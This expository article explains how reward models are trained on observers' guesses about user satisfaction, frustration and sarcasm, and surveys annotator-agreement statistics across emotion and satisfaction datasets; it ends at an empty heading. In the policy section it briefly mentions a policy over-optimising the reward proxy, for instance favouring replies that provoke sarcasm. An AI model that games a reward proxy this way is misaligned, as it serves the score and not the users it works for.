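# Reliability Limits of Reward Models Trained on Inferred User Satisfaction, Frustration and Sarcasm

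## How a guess about a user's feelings becomes a reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on labels that mark responses as good or bad, or one response as better than another. They then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with much of ChatGPT's success.

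In the standard version, a developer gets labels by asking people to compare responses, which is expensive. Chatbot users also react unprompted. They say thanks, complain, rephrase their question, or make a bitter joke. Evidence from what users say or do after a response is called implicit feedback. A reader can guess from it whether the user was satisfied, and that guess can be used in place of a rating.

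An inferred-state label is a guess about what a user felt or meant, made by someone or something other than that user. It is an observer label when a third party, either a person or a language model, assigns it after reading the text or hearing the speech. A self-report is the user's own statement of what they felt or meant. Observers agree only modestly with each other and with users' self-reports, and researchers disagree about how much this matters for a reward model trained on observer labels.

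### From a message to a policy update

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a script. The assistant sends new code and promises it works. The user runs it and writes back, "Great, it broke again."

The developer shows the exchange to three annotators and asks whether the user was satisfied. Two read the user's message as sarcasm and answer no. The third thinks the user is a tester who is glad to have reproduced a fault, and answers yes. The developer accepts the majority answer and stores a training example containing the conversation before the assistant's reply, the reply itself, and the label "dissatisfied", coded as 0. The example omits the two-to-one split. It also omits the user's message, because the reward model will later have to score replies to which no user has yet reacted.

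Real pipelines look much like this. In these two examples, a language model labeled most of the data. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, had a language model search chatbot conversations for thanks, corrections, complaints without a correction, requests for clarification and repeated questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral middle level and trained a reward model on the roughly 186,000 remaining examples.

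The reward model itself is usually a language model with one part exchanged. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual design, engineers remove the layer that predicts words and add a small one that outputs a single number. For a satisfied/dissatisfied label, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that number into a probability p that the user was satisfied. Training then minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "dissatisfied":

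$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Lambert gives this loss for answers marked correct or incorrect, but the formula works for any two labels. Suppose the model starts with p = 0.6 for the script reply. With the label 0, the loss is −log 0.4, about 0.92, and the training step lowers p. If the majority had agreed with the third annotator, the label would have been 1, the loss would have been −log 0.6, about 0.51, and the training step would have raised p. For replies the model cannot tell apart, the loss over a large dataset is lowest when p equals the share labelled "satisfied".

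Peng and colleagues used an extension of this loss for ordered levels. Their four remaining levels run from 1 to 4, and the model separately predicts the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each prediction has its own cross-entropy term. The reward is the expected level, which equals 1 plus the three probabilities, so a reply with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a reward of 2.1.

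The other common loss needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Conversations can supply those too, at the price of an assumption. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a user who rephrases a request gets a second reply to what is in effect the same question; if the second reply is better than the first, the two make a preference pair. In the example, the user might start over, and the assistant might this time ask for the error message before it touches the code. The second reply becomes the chosen one, y_c, and the first the rejected one, y_r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability of that preference as the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

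$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no fixed zero point, and a score of 3 does not by itself mean "satisfied".

The size of each correction also depends on the gap. Suppose the model scores the rejected reply 0.8 and the chosen one 0.2. The gap is −0.6, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. The gradient carries a weight of one minus that probability, here 0.65. Once training has opened a gap of +2, the weight falls to 0.12. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* treats this as a built-in focus on hard examples. But the weight approaches 1 as the model scores the rejected reply further above the chosen one, so a mislabelled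 pair that the model ranks correctly gets the same weight as a real mistake with the same gap.

Then comes the policy. In the last step of Lambert's three-step outline, the policy generates responses, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Another user turns up with another broken script. The policy drafts two replies, a confident patch that scores −0.4 and a request for the error message that scores 0.9. The average is 0.25. In the simplest kind of update, training raises the probability of the second reply in proportion to its surplus of 0.65 over the average and lowers the probability of the first in the same way. As *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) puts it, the language model comes to generate completions "that receive high reward". Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with,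 so the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, KL a measure of how far the two differ in the responses they produce, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and a policy can over-optimise a proxy.

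The policy gets one number for each of the two new replies, neither of which an annotator has read. Each number is based on thousands of earlier guesses about other people's moods. If enough sarcastic praise was mistaken for real praise in those guesses, training will favour the kind of reply that provokes sarcasm.

### What the label is a label of

An answer to "Was the user satisfied?" might record any of three things. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) distinguishes the emotion an author experiences, the emotion the author expresses in a post, and the emotion readers perceive in it. The expressed emotion can differ from the one experienced, and the perceived emotion from the one expressed. The user with the broken script may be tired and only slightly annoyed, but their mock enthusiasm expresses more annoyance than they feel. Two of the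 three annotators perceive contempt, and the third perceives delight.

To study the steps separately, Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 people who had written about events that moved them. The writers labelled what they had felt about the event and, separately, what they had expressed in the post. Three readers per post then tried to reconstruct the writers' answers for 1,440 of the posts. The writers also rated how well they remembered the event, which matters because self-reports contain errors too.

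Most datasets of emotion in text record only how readers interpreted the text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, accept this for some purposes. A dataset of toxic comments, for example, benefits from a range of outside perceptions, because how a comment strikes other people is a large part of what matters about it. The researchers object to relying on readers' labels when the target is the writer's private state, and they warn that misreadings can carry over into models trained on those labels.

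What counts as an error depends on what the reward model is supposed to predict. The label from the annotator who saw a pleased tester is valid if the target is how a message strikes readers. But if the target is the user's state, that annotator may be wrong, or right against the majority, and the three labels alone aren't enough to tell which. A reward model trained on observer labels learns to predict what observers perceive, so reading its score as user satisfaction assumes that perception tracks the user's state closely enough.

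Another problem is that a user can be correctly labeled "dissatisfied" even when the response was good. Peng and colleagues found that some users reacted angrily when a model correctly refused a sensitive request, and they added a separate step to find and correct these cases.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how closely, independent annotators' labels for the same item match. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012), a tutorial for psychologists, explains that methodologists rejected the percentage of matching labels as a measure of agreement because people who label at random also match some of the time. Two annotators who each mark a random 10% of cases as positive will agree on 82% of them.

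Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Hallgren works the calculation for two coders who judge whether 100 people are depressed. The same counts serve for two annotators who mark 100 messages as frustrated or not:

| | Annotator A: not frustrated | Annotator A: frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator B: not frustrated | 42 | 13 | 55 |
| Annotator B: frustrated | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

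The annotators match on 42 + 37 = 79 messages, so observed agreement is 0.79. Annotator A says "frustrated" half the time and annotator B 45% of the time. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "frustrated" with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 and both "not frustrated" with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could have been above chance:

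$$\kappa = \frac{0.79 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.58$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers have no settled rule for the minimum acceptable value. On one widely cited scale, 0.58 counts as "moderate". The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff was stricter and advised researchers to discount conclusions based on values below 0.67, though Hallgren notes that researchers often keep such data in published studies.

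Agreement between annotators is harder to interpret when one category is much more common than the others, as it is with user reactions. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, Peng and colleagues found that about 1% were openly positive. Two annotators who each labeled a random 1% of messages positive would agree on 98% of all messages, so high raw agreement here is almost no evidence that the labels are reliable. Kappa, by contrast, tends to be misleadingly low when one category dominates.

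Several measures closely related to kappa appear throughout this literature. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of annotators, missing labels, and ordered or numerical scales. The intraclass correlation measures the share of variance in numerical ratings that lies between items, so a large disagreement lowers it more than a small one.

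### Signal, error and the number of raters

The intraclass correlation rests on a simple model of what a rating is. In classical test theory, which Hallgren summarises, a rating is a signal plus an error:

$$\text{rating} = \text{signal} + \text{error}$$

If the two are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Reliability is the signal's share of the total:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

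A reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in the ratings comes from real differences between the items. Reliability depends on both the raters and the items. Annotators who can easily tell furious users from delighted ones will look unreliable on conversations in which nearly everyone is mildly content, because the users' feelings hardly vary while the annotators' errors stay the same size.

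Averaging changes the ratio. When k people rate the same item and their errors are independent, the mean of their ratings keeps the whole signal, while the variance of the error shrinks to one k-th of what it was. Writing ρ₁ for the reliability of a single rater and ρ_k for that of the mean of k raters, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

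$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read transcripts of conversations about films and rated, among other things, how satisfied the person looking for a recommendation would have been. After adjusting for some raters being stricter than others, the researchers estimated the reliability of a single satisfaction rating at 0.30. With five raters, the reliability rises to 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30) ≈ 0.68. The study's figure is 0.69 because its conversations averaged slightly more than five ratings each.

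Each additional rater improves reliability by less than the one before. When a single rater's reliability, ρ₁, is 0.30, three raters reach 0.56, ten reach 0.81 and twenty reach 0.90. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark that needs human ratings of drawings, rearranges the formula to calculate how many raters a target reliability requires. A target of 0.75 requires 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁ raters, rounded up, or seven when ρ₁ is 0.30.

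A dataset can have low agreement between annotators and still have reliable merged labels. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, notes that agreement scores do not depend on how many people label each item, whereas the reliability of the merged label tends to rise with that number. Kappa could be 0.4 with either three or thirty annotators per message, but the merged labels from thirty would be far more reliable.

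The formula also assumes that all raters are equally reliable and that every pair of raters is equally correlated. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to a panel of five language models from different companies and treats the result as an upper bound, because the assumption holds only roughly for that panel.

### Reliable and wrong

None of this arithmetic involves the user because, as Hallgren acknowledges, nobody can observe the signal directly. Analysts instead estimate it from whatever the raters have in common, including any mistakes they share.

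Validity is how well a label tracks what it is meant to measure, which in this case is the user's actual state. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Suppose five annotators all treat any message containing "thanks" as a sign of satisfaction. If a user writes "Thanks anyway" and gives up, all five will agree on the wrong label, and five more annotators with the same habit would choose it too. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with data from classrooms and tutoring software, warns that high agreement may reflect nothing more than heuristics the annotators share.

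These cases involve two kinds of error. Random error is independent from one annotator or occasion to the next, so it averages out. Shared, or systematic, error remains after averaging because most observers make it in the same direction on the same items. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, describes random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

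Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error more finely. In their model an observed label is the sum of four parts:

$$\text{label} = \text{truth} + \text{item error} + \text{annotator error} + \text{momentary error}$$

Item error comes from the message itself, for example when its wording misleads most readers. Annotator error is one person's lasting tendency, such as a habit of reading everything charitably. Momentary error comes from tiredness or distraction and changes from one session to the next. With many independent annotators, the annotator and momentary errors cancel. The item error is the same for everyone, so the average converges on the true value plus the item error, and no agreement score can separate the two. The total error is larger when a single language model labels the whole dataset, because asking it about each message five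 times removes some momentary error but leaves its lasting tendencies in every label.

As an invented example, suppose that the single-rater reliability is again 0.30, and that two thirds of the variance raters share reflects what users felt, while one third reflects a misreading common to all raters and unrelated to the feeling. As the number of raters grows, the reliability of their average rating approaches 1, but the average's correlation with what users felt approaches only the square root of two thirds, about 0.82. A different split could put that limit at 0.99 or 0.4 without changing how much the raters agree.

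Researchers who work with such labels hold four views of what modest agreement implies for a reward model:

- Agreement is a cap: a model that learns from people's labels cannot do better than those people agree with one another.
- Errors average out: annotators' mistakes are mostly independent, so a model that sees enough labels can become more accurate than any of the annotators who supplied them.
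- Errors are shared: observers tend to misread the same messages in the same direction, and a model that learns from more of their labels reproduces the misreading more faithfully.
- Disagreement is information: a two-to-one split reveals something real about the message or its readers, and a developer who reduces it to one label throws that away.

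## How far observers agree about satisfaction, emotion and sarcasm

All four views start from the same measurements. When people independently label the emotion or satisfaction in a message, their agreement, corrected for chance (kappa), is usually between 0.2 and 0.6, the range called "modest" in this debate. If two annotators each label half of a set of messages as frustrated, they give the same label to 60% of the messages at a kappa of 0.2 and 80% at a kappa of 0.6, compared with 50% expected by chance.

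Researchers have published agreement scores above 0.8 and around 0.1. High scores tend to come from projects with few categories or from annotators who settled their disagreements before anyone calculated the score, while low scores tend to come from rare or vague emotions.

### Sentiment and emotion in text

In *NepEMO* (2025), a dataset of Nepali Reddit posts, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 on sentiment polarity (whether a text is positive or negative). They worked in several phases and resolved conflicts as they went, so the figure does not measure agreement between independent first readings. Their kappa on the dataset's five emotions ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, so the dataset offers no evidence that polarity is easier to agree on than emotion.

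Independent readers agree much less. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 raters label about 58,000 English Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no emotion label in common. The researchers then drew two ratings per comment at random and calculated Cohen's kappa for each emotion. Kappa ranged from 0.10 for grief to 0.75 for gratitude and averaged 0.29.

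Agreement is below that average for several of the emotions closest to user dissatisfaction: annoyance (0.19), disappointment (0.18) and disapproval (0.23). Raters probably agree so well on gratitude because people express it in a few stock phrases that need little interpretation. That agreement would also cover users who write "Thanks anyway" and give up.

Demszky and colleagues also report that at least two raters agreed on at least one label for 94% of comments. This figure isn't directly comparable to 0.29, because it counts any match among up to five raters and isn't corrected for chance. Three or more raters agreed on a label for only 31% of comments.

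In *BRIGHTER*, annotators rated the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 3 in nearly 100,000 texts. The number of annotators per text ranges from two in Tatar to between five and thirty in English. The guidelines put frustration under anger and give "Why is the internet so slow today?!" as an example. *BRIGHTER* reports no kappa, only how often two random halves of a text's annotations produced the same class, which was more than 60% of the time. That percentage cannot be converted into a kappa because it is not corrected for chance.

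Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, used the individual English ratings to separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about its strength. They measured the first by entropy, which is 0 when annotators are unanimous. It averaged 0.22 for anger and 0.46 for fear or anxiety. Among annotators who perceived an emotion, the spread of intensity ratings was much the same for every emotion. The emotions therefore differed mainly in how far annotators agreed that they were present, and a developer who labels users as satisfied or dissatisfied makes the same kind of yes-or-no judgement. Entropy doesn't correct for base rates, though, so annotators will seem to agree about any emotion they rarely select.

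None of these label sets includes sarcasm, so their coefficients are at best indirect evidence of how far observers agree about it. Two annotators who both recognise "Great, it broke again" as sarcastic may still label it with different emotions, such as annoyance and disappointment. The GoEmotions raters also read each comment without seeing its author or forum, which readers often need to know to tell mock praise from real praise. Observers can also agree with each other and still miss sarcasm the writer intended. In satisfaction labels, sarcasm can cause unusually large disagreements. Most disagreements on a five-point scale are between neighbouring values, but an annotator who misses the sarcasm may choose a 5 where another chooses a 1.

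### Emotion in speech

Listeners who hear tone of voice as well as words agree only a little better, if at all. *IEMOCAP* (Busso, 2008) describes twelve hours of recordings of actors talking in pairs. Three evaluators watched each conversation in order and labelled every turn with one or more of nine categories, including frustration, or with "other". Fleiss' kappa was 0.27 overall, 0.34 for improvised scenes and 0.20 for scripted plays, in which characters move gradually from one emotion to another.

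Annotators agree somewhat more on two other widely used speech datasets. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 for MELD, with three annotators, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for CREMA-D, with about ten annotators per clip.

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025) covers natural speech from podcasts. At least five people labelled each clip with one of eight primary emotions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.41 overall and ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 across parts of the corpus. The same people rated three attributes on seven-point scales, with alphas of 0.51 for valence (negative to positive), 0.44 for arousal (calm to active) and 0.39 for dominance (weak to strong).

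In IEMOCAP, evaluators agreed more on valence, the closest counterpart in speech to sentiment polarity, than on any other attribute. Busso reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 for valence, but this is the reliability of two evaluators' ratings combined. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of a single evaluator is about 0.68. That is still high, and it is better evidence than NepEMO's that observers find it easier to tell positive from negative than to identify particular emotions.

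### Satisfaction and frustration

For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), Sun, Zhang and colleagues hired 40 annotators to rate user satisfaction in 6,800 dialogues about shopping, bookings and films. At least three annotators rated each dialogue on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.57, near the top of the modest range.

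That figure may not hold elsewhere. The researchers removed the results of annotators who were inconsistent with the others, which tends to raise the score. Annotators could also rate largely by the task and ignore the user's mood, because a 1 meant that the system had failed to understand and fulfil the request, and a 5 meant that it had done both completely and efficiently. They rated satisfaction before each user message, based on the conversation up to that point. A developer who wants annotators to infer satisfaction from the user's next message is giving them a different task.

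About 83% of the ratings in the finished dataset are a 3, the middle value, and fewer than 1% are a 1 or a 5. If individual annotators used the scale in those proportions, they would match on about 70% of messages by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean they matched on about 87%. Most of those matches would be on unremarkable messages rated 3.

Frustration usually appears as one emotion label among several. In IEMOCAP it was the majority label for about a quarter of the turns that had a majority label. On those turns, 74% of the evaluators' votes were for frustration, 11% for anger and 7% for neutral. The 74% shows less agreement than it seems to, because two votes out of three already make 67%. Frustration also received 17% of the votes where the majority chose anger and 13% where the majority chose neutral. Confusing frustration with anger does little harm to a satisfied/dissatisfied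 label because both are negative, but confusing it with neutral can change the label.

### Müller and colleagues' study of film recommendations

Müller and colleagues made the most detailed study of whether outside readers can judge satisfaction. They took 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another, who played the user of a recommender system. They recruited 124 crowd workers and kept the 117 who passed their quality checks. Each worker rated nine conversations from the point of view of the person looking for a film, plus a deliberately poor one as a control. This produced 1,053 annotations, four to eight per conversation. Each annotation had 18 five-point ratings, one for each dimension of a questionnaire about conversational recommenders.

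Satisfaction and accuracy tied as the most reliable dimensions, at 0.30 for a single rater and 0.69 for the average of about five. Social qualities were less reliable, with rapport at 0.15 for one rater and 0.47 for the average, and humanness at 0.12 and 0.41. By the Spearman–Brown formula, humanness would need about 16 raters to match the reliability of satisfaction with five.

A second analysis of the same ratings gave a reliability of exactly zero for 17 of the 18 dimensions, satisfaction among them. The two analyses divide up a rating differently:

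$$\text{one-way: } y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{crossed: } y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

Here y is rater j's score for conversation i, μ is the overall mean, u is the conversation's contribution, v is the rater's strictness, and e is what is left over. The one-way model has no term for strictness, and Müller and colleagues think this explains the zeros.

An invented example shows how it could. A strict rater gives three conversations 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The raters rank the conversations identically, but their scores for each conversation are 2 points apart, while the conversations' averages (2, 3 and 4) differ by only 1 point from one to the next. The one-way model counts the gaps between the raters as random error. That much error could produce the differences between the averages on its own, so the estimated reliability is zero.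 The crossed model attributes the gaps to the raters. The estimated variance is then 1 between conversations, 2 between raters and 0 left over, so the reliability of a single rating is 1/(1 + 2 + 0), or 0.33.

The seventeen exact zeros in the actual study look more like a failure in fitting the model than a fact about the raters. Strictness probably does not explain them. The same two people rated everything in the invented case, but in the study each conversation had about five raters, assigned at random from 117, so some conversations got stricter raters than others. Strictness then adds to the differences between conversations as well as those within them, and the one-way estimate should be close to the crossed model's single-rater figure, which also counts strictness as error. Both are 0.22 for transparency, the one exception to the zeros. Krippendorff's alpha also counts a strict rater's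 lower scores as disagreement, and it was 0.28 for satisfaction. The figure of 0.30 does not depend on the zeros.

The study also found a strong halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every specific judgement. Müller and colleagues averaged the ratings of each conversation and checked which dimensions correlated. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy formed the tightest group. A second group covered user control and how adaptable and attentive the system seemed, and a third covered accuracy, usefulness, understanding and other signs of competence. The three groups were also closely related to one another. Only rapport, humanness, novelty, explainability and the adequacy of the interaction correlated less with the rest, and part of that difference may be noise, because unreliable scores correlate weakly with everything.

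If the halo explanation is right, observers' "satisfaction" ratings mostly measure whether the conversation seemed good. But good recommendations may actually make people more satisfied, more trusting and more willing to buy. The study had no ratings from the people looking for films, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Annotators per item | What they labelled | Coefficient | Value |
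|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NepEMO* | 3 | sentiment | Fleiss' kappa, after resolving conflicts | 0.87 |
| Demszky and colleagues | 3 or 5 | 27 emotions | Cohen's kappa per emotion | 0.10–0.75 |
| *BRIGHTER* | 2–30 | emotion intensity, 0–3 | split-half match | over 60% |
| Busso | 3 | nine emotions in speech, or "other" | Fleiss' kappa | 0.27 |
| *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* | 5 or more | eight emotions in speech | kappa | 0.41 |
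| *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* | 5 or more | valence, 1–7 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.51 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 or more | satisfaction, 1–5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.57 |
| Müller and colleagues | 4–8 | satisfaction, 1–5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.28 |

The kappas for emotion categories are roughly comparable with each other, but not directly with the alphas for valence and satisfaction. On a numerical or ordered scale, alpha counts a 4 against a 5 as a small disagreement, whereas an ordinary kappa counts it as a complete one. Even two alphas may not be comparable. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) uses a version that gives partial credit when annotators choose overlapping sets of emotions, whereas plain alpha for categories gives none.

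Kappa also depends on which items are included in the calculation. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (Shamsi and Tahon, 2022) gives a kappa of 0.48 for IEMOCAP and 0.23 for an earlier release of MSP-Podcast, which makes IEMOCAP's acted speech look twice as reliable as MSP-Podcast's natural speech. The 0.48 matches a figure Busso calculated after merging some categories and excluding every turn without a majority label. With all turns and the original categories, IEMOCAP's kappa is 0.27, and most of the difference disappears.

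### What raises and lowers agreement

Annotators agree more when they have fewer categories. When Busso merged happiness with excitement, and put fear, disgust and surprise under "other", kappa over all turns rose from 0.27 to 0.35 without any relabelling. In *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), three annotators choosing only between "angry", "calm" and "panic" reached 0.86. But agreement doesn't depend only on the number of categories. *ArPanEmo* (2023), a dataset of Arabic online posts about the pandemic, has ten labels and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71.

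The overlap between categories may matter more. For *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three research assistants labelled 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, giving each sentence up to three of eight emotions. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. The two assistants who labelled most of the book had at least one emotion in common on 62% of sentences, while their first choices matched on 42%. When one of them chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. A coarser scale that put both emotions under "negative" would count many of those disagreements as agreement, but it would not resolve disagreements over whether a sentence expresses any emotion at all.

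Blank answers can also look like disagreement. The third assistant labelled only 184 sentences. Ohman and Koufakou used the F1 score to measure agreement between pairs of assistants. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two people assign an emotion to the same sentences. When blanks were counted as "no emotion", the third assistant scored about 0.08 with each of the others. On the 184 labelled sentences alone, the scores were 0.39 and 0.38. Those sentences may have been easier, since the other two assistants also agreed more on them, so the true figure probably lies in between.

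Kappa can fall steeply when one category dominates, even if the annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose two annotators independently recognise 90% of messages from frustrated users and correctly label 90% of the rest as not frustrated. They agree on 82% of messages however common frustration is. If half the messages come from frustrated users, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% do, each annotator labels 14% of messages as frustrated, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25.

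Researchers often call high agreement with a low kappa a paradox and discount the low kappa. In *UrduSpeech* (2026), a speech corpus, 93% of listener ratings are a 4 or a 5. About 88% of the ratings agree to within a point, but Fleiss' kappa is only 0.14, which the paper attributes to the lack of variation in a consistently good dataset. That explanation is fair if the aim is to show that the recordings are good, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to find rare cases. In the example with 5% frustrated users, about two thirds of the messages that an annotator marks as frustrated come from users who are not frustrated. The low kappa is a fair warning here, because a reward model trained on one annotator's labels would learn about frustration mostly from false alarms.

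The effect of context is less clear. GoEmotions raters read isolated comments, IEMOCAP evaluators watched whole conversations in order, and the Hemingway annotators read the entire novel first, yet agreement was low in all three. The datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of context. Context should help when one missing fact would settle the matter, as when an earlier message shows that the user's script did fail, but in a novel it may give readers more to interpret.

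Training annotators appears to improve agreement substantially. In 2021 the MSP-Podcast team found that some of its crowd workers were probably bots, including some that labelled every clip in a batch as "happy". The team moved the work to students chosen with a screening test and sent each a weekly report ranking their agreement with the others. Students who fell below a threshold had to relabel clips on which they had differed from the others, and then saw the others' answers. The team also discarded about 45,000 annotations from 430 unreliable crowd workers and had students relabel the clips. Kappa is now 0.41, compared with the 0.23 that Shamsi and Tahon gave for the earlier release, although the corpus also changed in other ways.

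Excluding bots removes noise, but training students to match their colleagues raises agreement whether or not the colleagues are right about the speaker. On another set of recordings, *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found a concordance of only 0.35 between listeners' averaged valence ratings and the speakers' own.

### Experts, lay raters and language models

Professional training also makes a difference, though not on every question. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected a language model's replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Raters judged how far each reply soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's own view of who or what was to blame. These judgements concern the reply, not the user's feelings, but developers collect similar ones when deciding which replies to reward.

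Two clinically trained annotators each rated 60 replies. Their agreement, measured with a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsement. The endorsement figure is very uncertain because there were so few replies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 American adults without clinical training, about three of whom rated each reply. The reliability of a single lay rater was just under 0.3 for soothing and reframing and 0.08 for endorsement. These figures are intraclass correlations, which are almost the same quantity as the experts' weighted kappa, so the difference in statistics does not explain the gap between the groups. Taking the majority vote of the lay raters did not close the gap, since it caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked.

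Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with each other at 0.75 or higher on all three behaviours, and with the average of the two experts at 0.63 to 0.72. On endorsement, the models agreed with each other far more than the experts did. The models may have applied the written rubric more consistently, or they may share tendencies that the experts lack. Chi and colleagues caution that model judges can have the same blind spots as the model-written text they judge.

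## The view that annotator agreement caps what a model can achieve

On this view, if two annotators agree about a user's frustration 73% of the time, a model that agrees with them 73% of the time has reached the limit, and only better labels could improve it.

The idea is much older than reward models. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) asked how well a program could choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "sentence" in law and in grammar. They estimated the upper bound from agreement among human judges, assuming that researchers can measure a program only as well as they can get reliable judgements from people. They also noted that the bound depends heavily on the judges' instructions. An earlier researcher had found 68% agreement, while they found 96.8% under quite different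 conditions.

The original bound was a limit on measurement, but other researchers turned it into a limit on accuracy. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that assert the cap. One still refers to "our ability to measure automated performance", while another calls agreement an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier". None cites a source for the claim, and a professional literature search found none.

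Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, took as their main hypothesis that annotator agreement caps a classifier's performance. They tested it on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, which native speakers had labelled negative, neutral or positive. They measured both annotator agreement and classifier performance with Krippendorff's alpha, and retrained the classifier each time they added 10,000 tweets. In Polish, the classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, at an alpha of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the annotators. In Slovenian, it levelled off at 0.46, compared with 0.49 for the annotators. In English, it had reached 0.52, still below the annotators' 0.61.

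The classifier scored above the annotators in Bulgarian, in German and on a set of tweets about Dow Jones stocks. Mozetič and colleagues blame problems with the annotation and advise against using agreement as a ceiling when alpha is below 0.4. Many published agreement scores for emotion and satisfaction are that low, so this exception applies to them.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It describes a system in which a language model acts as a visitor to a website and then recommends improvements. Another language model judged whether each recommendation was useful. On 43 recommendations, its kappa with the majority vote of three human experts was 0.48, while the experts' kappa with one another averaged 0.724. The researchers took 0.724, rather than 1, as "the appropriate ceiling".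 They therefore credited the judge with 67% of human agreement. A newer model reached a kappa of 0.59, or 82%.

The experts' kappa was 0.724 after a debate in which they changed nine labels. Before the debate it was 0.38, and a judge at 0.48 would have reached 127% of that "ceiling".

### The case for a cap

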